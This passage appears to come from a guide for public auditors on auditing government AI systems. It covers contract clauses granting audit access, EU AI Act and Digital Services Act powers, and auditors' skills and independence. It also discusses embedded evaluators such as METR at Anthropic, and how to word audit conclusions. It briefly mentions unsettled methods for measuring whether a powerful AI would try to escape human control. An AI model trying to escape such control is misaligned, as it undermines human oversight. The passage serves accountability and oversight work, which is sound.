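An agency can obtain many of these rights by contract, without a new law. Coglianese and Lampmann argue in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* that procurement officers can start at once, adapt the terms to each use of AI and revise them as the technology changes. Most agencies lack the staff to build their own AI, so they have to negotiate with suppliers anyway. For the letter-summarising assistant, the contract should include at least the following terms.

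| Subject | What the supplier agrees to | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Give the agency and its public auditor the information they ask for, by a deadline, in a usable format and at no extra charge | A dispute over payment, as in Connecticut |
| Subcontractors | Put the same duties into its contracts with other companies, and disclose before signing any that would not accept them | The auditor's access ends at the supplier without the agency having known that it would |
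| Documentation | Deliver the design, data sources, instructions and test results for each version | Staff reconstruct the reasons for a decision years later |
| Test access | Let the auditor run test cases on the version in use, and on a separate copy with other settings | The auditor can read about the system but cannot check its behaviour |
| Model changes | Notify the agency before changing the model, instructions or filters, and pass on notices from the developer | The agency relies on tests of a version it no longer uses |
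| Data retention | Keep inputs, outputs and version identifiers for an agreed period, and hand them over when the contract ends | The evidence disappears when the agency changes supplier |
| Confidentiality | Accept that the auditor will protect trade secrets but may publish findings, including error rates | The supplier shows the auditor everything and then blocks the report |

The contract should name the public auditor. The auditor is not a party to the contract, so a clause that gives rights only to "the customer" may leave the auditor dependent on the agency to use them. An agency that the audit would embarrass has little reason to press its supplier. If national law does not allow a contract to give rights to a third party, the agency can at least commit to demanding whatever the auditor requests.

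The clause on subcontractors is the hardest to obtain. A small software company cannot force one of the world's largest AI developers to give a country's auditors access, and an agency that insists on the clause may receive no bids. It is more realistic to require the supplier to disclose what auditors will be unable to examine. The agency can then decide whether to accept a model about which the developer will reveal little, and what extra tests to run itself.

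Retention raises a similar difficulty, because the supplier can keep its own logs for five years, but nobody can rerun the language model if the developer withdraws it after two. The contract can require the supplier to run an agreed set of test letters through the old model before the developer switches it off, and to keep the complete results. A later auditor will not be able to run new tests on the old model, but will have some independent means of comparing it with its successor.

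Finally, the contract needs a penalty for suppliers that refuse an auditor's requests. Letting the agency withhold part of each payment until the supplier has answered outstanding requests, such as a request for a log file, may be more effective than threatening to terminate the contract. Termination is often not a credible threat, because an agency that has moved all its claims onto a system cannot quickly stop using it.

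### Who has access under European law

The EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, both give strong powers to demand information, mostly to regulators.

| Who may demand access | What they may obtain | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law | Documentation and the data used for training, validation and testing; source code under stricter conditions | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
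| National bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | Documentation that the AI Act requires, if they need it for their work; they can also ask a market surveillance authority to organise a test | Concerning high-risk systems |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Documents and, for an evaluation, access to the model, including source code | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
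| European Commission and national coordinators, under the Digital Services Act | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of how algorithms work and how the company tested them | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Researchers approved by a national coordinator | Data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health | The same platforms and search engines |

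Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can get access to source code only as a last resort. It must give reasons for its request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted the tests it can do with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. This order makes sense where documents are enough to assess compliance, but a regulator who was satisfied with the documents about the Dutch probation software might never have asked for the code that contained the errors.

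The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer that refuses it information or access up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The delayed rules for most high-risk systems apply from December 2027, and until then a national authority may find that a provider has not yet written the documents the authority wants to see. Approved researchers have been able to apply for platforms' non-public data since October 2025.

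Neither law gives these powers to SAIs. An SAI could use the provision for fundamental-rights bodies only if its country had also made it responsible for enforcing such rights, which audit offices do not normally do. An SAI would not ordinarily qualify for data under the Digital Services Act either, because approved researchers must belong to a research organisation. The act would also be of little use for the benefits agency's systems, since neither the agency nor its supplier runs a very large platform.

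SAIs in the EU therefore depend on their national audit laws, on contracts and on the regulators. An SAI could tell a market surveillance authority about a suspected fault and suggest an investigation. But the authority decides whether to investigate, and confidentiality rules may prevent it from sharing what it finds. It also examines whether the product complies with the AI Act, not whether the agency spent public money well. An SAI can also audit the authority, though this would mainly show whether the authority does its job.

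The AI Act may help SAIs more through the documents it makes companies write. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models information about what they can and cannot do. Once the supplier of the letter-summarising assistant has this information, an auditor with rights against the supplier can request it without going to the developer. The documents will be incomplete, because the developer may protect its trade secrets, but they give the auditor something specific to request. Auditors outside the EU can ask for them too if the supplier also sells in the EU.

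### Suppliers' objections and the power to refuse a purchase

Suppliers object to broad audit rights partly because of trade secrets, which a duty of confidentiality can largely protect. Some of their other objections are harder to answer. A developer with customers in 50 countries could face 50 audit offices, each with its own questions and required format. Its logs may mix one agency's data with data from other customers, who have not agreed to let a foreign auditor see it. Small companies may also decide that public contracts are not worth the trouble, which would leave agencies with fewer bidders and perhaps higher prices.

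Suppliers can reduce the first burden by commissioning one independent examination and giving the report to all their customers. Cloud companies already do this for their IT controls, and the Utah auditors relied on such a report about Amazon. But the supplier chooses and pays the examiner, and the report may not cover what a particular auditor needs to know. A general examination of a language model would not have shown how often the benefits agency's assistant leaves out changes in a claimant's household. A public auditor can accept the report for the questions it covers but needs a right to request more information on the others. Suppliers could deal with much of the second objection by keeping each public customer's logs separate from the start.

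More fundamentally, nobody has to sell to the government, and a public body can refuse to buy a system that its auditors cannot check. Governments already use purchasing to pursue other aims, such as preventing discrimination by their contractors. The US federal government alone spends about $500 billion a year on contracts, according to Coglianese and Lampmann, who suggest that suppliers who accept stricter terms for public customers may find it easier to adopt them for all customers.

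Only a fraction of that sum pays for AI, and the total is a poor measure of a single agency's bargaining power. Coglianese and Lampmann mainly discuss custom systems, for which an agency can write the specification and choose between bidders. A town council that wants an ordinary office program with a built-in AI assistant will have to accept the supplier's standard terms or do without. Agencies would do better to negotiate jointly, and a central purchasing body could refuse those terms on behalf of hundreds of them.

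An agency may also have alternatives to a developer that refuses access. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and a supplier can run such a model on computers that the agency controls. The auditor can then test, copy and keep the exact version in use without asking the developer. The auditor may still lack information about the training data, and the model may perform less well than the best commercial ones. For summarising letters, a slightly weaker model that auditors can examine may well be the better purchase.

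Rejecting the assistant over an audit clause can also harm claimants, if it would have saved caseworkers enough time to pay benefits two weeks sooner. The agency should therefore ask for more audit access where mistakes do more damage. It could buy, on standard terms, a tool that translates its own press releases, because staff can check every translation before publishing it. For a system that influences who receives a benefit, the agency needs full audit rights against the supplier and, if the developer will not cooperate, enough test access for the auditor to measure the system's errors.

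An agency has most of its bargaining power before it signs a contract. Once its staff depend on a system and the supplier holds several years of its records, the agency will find it much harder to refuse the supplier's terms. Public auditors can help by reading draft contracts or publishing standard clauses, as long as they leave the choice of supplier to the agency, since they may have to audit that choice later. They can also ask agencies for a list of AI contracts due for renewal in the next two years, since renewal gives an agency another chance to negotiate.

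## Whether auditors have the skills and independence to give assurance

Even if the benefits agency and its supplier give an auditor full access to the fraud model, its training data, the logs and the contract, that isn't enough for Parliament to rely on the auditor's conclusion. The audit office also needs staff who can interpret the evidence, criteria it set in advance, independence from the organisations it examines, a check on its own work and the right to publish.

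An auditor without the right skills may repeat the agency's mistakes. For example, one who knows only the agency's fairness test could rerun it and approve a model that wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest single parents but 3.4 per cent of other honest claimants.

The auditor should also set the acceptable gap beforehand, say at two percentage points. Otherwise the agency can object that the auditor chose the limit to make the model fail.

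A colleague who had no part in the audit should be able to get the same rates from the same data. This reviewer needs the same access as the auditor, so a contract that lets only named auditors see the supplier's files would prevent a proper review.

An auditor's right to publish makes its favourable reports more credible. If the agency can block reports it dislikes, readers of a favourable one can't tell whether the auditor also wrote unfavourable ones.

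### Skills in audit offices

In a survey by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit body, most EU supreme audit institutions (SAIs) named insufficient technical skills among the challenges that AI would bring. They also mentioned legal duties, tight budgets and the number of disciplines involved. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) cites the survey in its review of what SAIs had published about AI. The survey was about AI's effects on audit offices in general, so it doesn't show how many of them could test a model today.

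Auditors are also short of equipment. To rerun a large model, they need enough computing power, often from a cloud service, and someone who knows how to use it. Recruitment is difficult too. Genaro-Moya and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of American graduates who specialised in AI chose jobs in government over those in companies or universities.

Some audit offices already have some of the skills because they build AI tools for their own work. Brazil's federal audit court has used a program called Alice since 2017 to search public tenders for irregularities. People who build such a program have to choose training data and decide how many false alarms to accept, so they should know what to ask an agency that has done the same.

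The UK's National Audit Office, in *The NAO’s AI Strategy* (2026), describes how it expects its ability to audit AI to develop:

| Stage | Period | Audits of government AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Since 2025 | Develop methods and skills, and find out where government uses AI |
| Evidenced value | 2026–27 | Complete a small number of case studies |
| Embedded and scalable | 2027–29 | Use consistent methods in priority audits |
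| Business as usual | 2030–35 | Assess AI routinely, with established methods |
| Adaptive and future ready | From 2035 | Adjust the methods as AI and its risks change |

The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) helped write the 2020 white paper on auditing machine learning, so it has known for years which tests to run, but it does not yet have an established way of running them across government. A working group is to study in 2026–27 what skills and methods the NAO needs, and the NAO will update its workforce plans the following year. Australia's audit office is in a similar position and wants to build technical skills before it tests models.

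This timetable is realistic for an organisation that also has to audit the government's accounts every year, but it is slow for auditing AI, because an agency could replace its fraud model several times before 2030. The NAO can shorten the wait by starting with tests that need few specialists, such as comparing a model's parameters with its specification or asking a chatbot real questions.

One of the NAO's measures of success is that its teams are "confident and capable" when they audit AI-enabled services. Staff surveys can measure confidence, but a direct test is a better measure of capability. The office could copy a model that an agency no longer uses, plant ten faults (such as a wrong parameter or an overlap between training and test data) in the copy, and count how many a team finds.

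### Hiring, sharing and contracting specialists

An audit office can hire specialists, share them with other audit offices or contract outside experts. Each choice carries a different risk to independence.

| Source of expertise | Main advantage | Risk to independence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Knowledge stays in the office | They may have worked for the agency or supplier, or hope to | Keep them off systems they helped build, and make them declare job applications |
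| Specialists from other audit offices | A larger team, whose members can check each other | Their own office may want to avoid trouble with a supplier or government | Let only the office responsible for the audit decide what to conclude |
| Contracted experts | Rare skills at short notice | They may also work for the supplier, or want its business | Make them disclose their clients, and ban work for the supplier for a set period |

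Small offices have a further reason to share specialists. Suppose an office does two technical audits a year, each requiring 80 days of specialist work and 20 days of review. That makes 200 days, or about one person's working year. The office can justify hiring one specialist, but that person can't review their own work. Three such offices could employ three specialists between them, at the same cost per office, and have each audit reviewed by a specialist who didn't work on it.

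Sharing specialists is harder across borders, because the law may not let a foreign auditor see claimants' records. The visiting specialist can still write the test program and check the method on invented records, while local staff run the program on the real ones. An audit office could also borrow a data scientist from its own government's central AI unit, but this would be a mistake if the unit had advised the agency on the model.

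Contractors are often the quickest solution, but they are the hardest to keep independent because firms that know a supplier's systems well tend to do business with that supplier. For example, the AI developer Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture uses Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, on a larger scale than any other customer. Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture may still do honest work, but an audit office would have trouble defending a contractor with such ties to the company being evaluated.

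An audit office that contracts outside experts must remain responsible for the audit's conclusion. Its own staff need to understand the experts' method well enough to challenge it, and the contract should require the experts to hand over their programs and working notes. Otherwise the office may have to hire them again to check whether the agency has corrected any faults they found.

AI tools can do some of the specialists' work, such as reading code or writing a test, but relying on them could weaken auditors' independence. The National Audit Office plans to introduce Microsoft's Copilot assistant for its staff in 2026–27. If it later audits a department's use of Copilot, it will be examining a product its own auditors depend on. It could reduce this problem by having another company's model repeat the important steps of the analysis and checking a sample of the results by hand.

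### Private evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have begun to give some private organisations, under agreements, much deeper access than most public auditors can get. These organisations assess the risks of the developers' models and practices, not how government bodies use AI. Their experience is still useful to public auditors because it shows which problems remain once an evaluator has access.

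In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic provides office space and equipment, and the six have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and Anthropic decides what falls within them.

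In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Two months earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for this kind of access. It explains that outside evaluators often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. They could not have caught the problems behind incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but the argument is sound. Public auditors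 have a similar reason to look at how an agency developed its model, but they should not help design it, or they will later have to judge their own advice.

The table compares the two arrangements with the position of an audit office.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Audit office under statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company | Law |
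| Scope | Risk assessments, with access like that of internal risk staff | Agreed for each assessor | The auditor decides, within the legal mandate |
| Company's or agency's control over publication | No veto, but can require redactions in agreed categories | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Usually a right to comment, plus any limits set by law |
| Recipient of the report | The public | The public | Parliament and, normally, the public |

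Statutory auditors may face limits on publication too. Australia's audit act, for example, lets the Attorney-General keep certain sensitive information out of a public report. But parliament set that limit and can change it, whereas a private evaluator has to negotiate what it can publish with the company it is examining.

#### What METR could publish

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, shows what these terms mean in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving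 its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and explain whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

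METR's access still let the public learn that Anthropic was much less sure of one of its claims than readers of its public report would have thought. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR could compare this with a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

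METR staff also disagreed publicly with Anthropic in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic, but it doesn't show how METR would act if a criticism threatened its access.

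Because of the redactions, outside readers can check whether METR's reasoning is consistent but not whether the evidence supports its estimate. A public auditor's report would be hard to review for the same reason if it had to leave out a supplier's secrets. A second audit office could examine the complete file in confidence and publish its opinion of the work.

#### Money and authority

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among evaluators' needs and specifies that they should not own shares in the company. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research report. It is funded by donations, though AI companies also give it access and tokens, the units in which they sell model use. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. It therefore relied partly on the company's model to examine the company.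 If the model made systematic mistakes about its developer, it could distort the results even if nobody at the company intended this, so the important calculations need an independent check.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would generally disqualify someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

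Legal authority matters most. Staff can declare friendships and stay off particular cases, and donors can pay for more staff, but METR can't give itself a legal right to stay in the building. An audit office's staff also often work in the offices of the agency they audit and use its computers. The agency can be slow or unhelpful, but it can't lawfully end the audit because it dislikes the findings.

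Statute does not guarantee an audit office's independence, because a government can still cut the office's budget or appoint a timid auditor general. Public auditors therefore need both a legal right of access to the agency and a budget and appointment process that the government of the day doesn't control.

### Outside auditors and government evaluators in the United States

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, AI developers pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", in Anthropic's words. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

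The auditors may therefore start before there are common criteria to audit against. They can use January to learn how a company works, but they should wait for the standards before reaching a conclusion about its controls. Otherwise each auditor would have to choose its own criteria, and readers wouldn't be able to compare the six companies.

The companies will also hire their own auditors, which Anthropic acknowledges is a problem. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) admits that there is no settled system for paying independent evaluators, and no standard for what they may see or how they should report. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a common pool or from governments. EconoTimes reports that the company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

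The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would give government evaluators legal authority and place them inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it was still a discussion draft on 4 December 2026, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most would not begin until the middle of 2028.

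These evaluators would not depend on the companies for access, but they would work for a regulator in the Commerce Department. They would be government supervisors, like the Dutch justice inspectorate, rather than public auditors. A president who wanted American companies to move faster could pressure the evaluators. GAO, which reports to Congress, could examine whether the regulator was doing its job, but it would need access to the evaluators' files.

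Neither arrangement covers how a government body uses AI, but the reports could help a public auditor who has no rights against a foreign developer. An auditor examining the assistant that summarises claimants' letters, for example, might learn from a report whether the developer tells customers before it changes a model. The auditor would still have to measure how often the assistant leaves out important facts.

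### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

An audit can do harm if people trust it too much. Gyges finds the suggestion that METR could be a meaningful check on Anthropic suspicious enough to look like an attempt to avoid real oversight. In public audit, a minister told that "the auditors have looked at it" may reject a more thorough investigation, and a claimant who complains may be told the same thing.

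Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies' safety is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

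Cotra's objection applies more to broad questions, such as whether a chatbot is "safe" or a department uses AI "responsibly", than to the benefits agency's model. For that model, an auditor can define a false positive rate, set a limit and measure whether the model exceeds it. An auditor who can't turn a broad question into criteria should choose a narrower one.

Defenders of imperfect audits reply that auditors can state the limits of their reports. METR, for example, said of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. In November it said that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. Readers can tell from these statements how much of each report they have to take on trust.

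Some readers do seem to notice the limits. The headlines of both Bot Mutiny and Brinsa mention the redactions as well as the estimate. But these writers follow AI closely. A busy member of parliament may read only a grade or a summary, so an auditor who puts the limits on page 40 does little to prevent false comfort.

If an auditor refuses to audit, the minister can still quote the agency's own fairness test, and nobody will have looked for a gap between single parents and other claimants. A limited audit is usually better than none if the auditor answers an important question and states plainly what remains open. If it is clear from the start that the agency will provide only a presentation and a policy document, it is better to report the lack of access than to publish an audit of the model.

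### Wording a conclusion

The wording should change with the evidence. Suppose the auditor's criterion for the fraud-check model in 2026 is that the false positive rate for single parents may be at most two percentage points higher than for other claimants. Complete evidence consists of every score, the results of staff checks on the flagged claims, and checks on a random sample of the rest.

| Evidence | Suitable conclusion |
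|---|---|
| Complete | "The agency's selection of claims in 2026 did not meet the criterion. The model wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of honest single parents and 3.4 per cent of other honest claimants." |
| Records missing for January to June | "The selection did not meet the criterion from July to December 2026. We cannot conclude on January to June, because the agency had deleted the records." |
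| Training data missing | "The selection did not meet the criterion. We could not establish the cause, because the supplier did not give us the training data." |
| Scores refused | "We cannot conclude whether the selection met the criterion, because the agency refused to give us the scores. We requested them on 2 March and 6 April 2027." |

Auditors can sometimes reach a firm conclusion even when evidence is missing. Suppose the agency lost the scores of 1,000 of the 10,000 honest single parents, but its records of other claimants are complete. Of the 9,000 single parents whose scores remain, the model flagged 900. Even if it flagged none of the missing 1,000, the rate for all single parents would be 9 per cent, far above the limit of 5.4 per cent (3.4 plus two). The auditor can therefore report that the model failed the criterion.

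If the agency had lost 5,000 scores and the model had flagged 500 of the other 5,000, the lowest possible rate across all 10,000 would be 5 per cent, which is within the limit. The auditor could then report a rate of 10 per cent among the single parents with records, but could not draw a firm conclusion about all single parents. By the same calculation, the conclusion holds if fewer than about 4,600 scores are missing.

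When the agency refuses access, the auditor should not write "We found no evidence of unequal treatment". That would be true only because the auditor had no evidence at all, and most readers would take it as good news. The auditor should also not treat the refusal as proof of discrimination, since the agency may be hiding something else or may be badly advised.

An auditor who lacks the figures to judge whether an agency's model treats groups fairly can sometimes still reach a firm conclusion on a different criterion. If the law or the agency's own policy requires it to be able to demonstrate fair treatment, an agency that can't or won't produce the figures has failed that requirement. The auditor can then report that the agency did not demonstrate fair treatment and that the audit could not determine whether the treatment was fair.

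Sometimes the auditor has seen all the evidence but can't publish part of it, perhaps because publication would help fraudsters. The report should then state that the auditor saw the withheld material, who asked for its removal and whether the conclusion depends on it. If the law permits, the auditor can also show the full version to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

The most important limit on a conclusion belongs in the same sentence. If an auditor writes "The model met the criterion" and adds in the next sentence that this holds only for July to December, a minister can quote the first sentence alone. "From July to December 2026, the model met the criterion" is harder to misuse.
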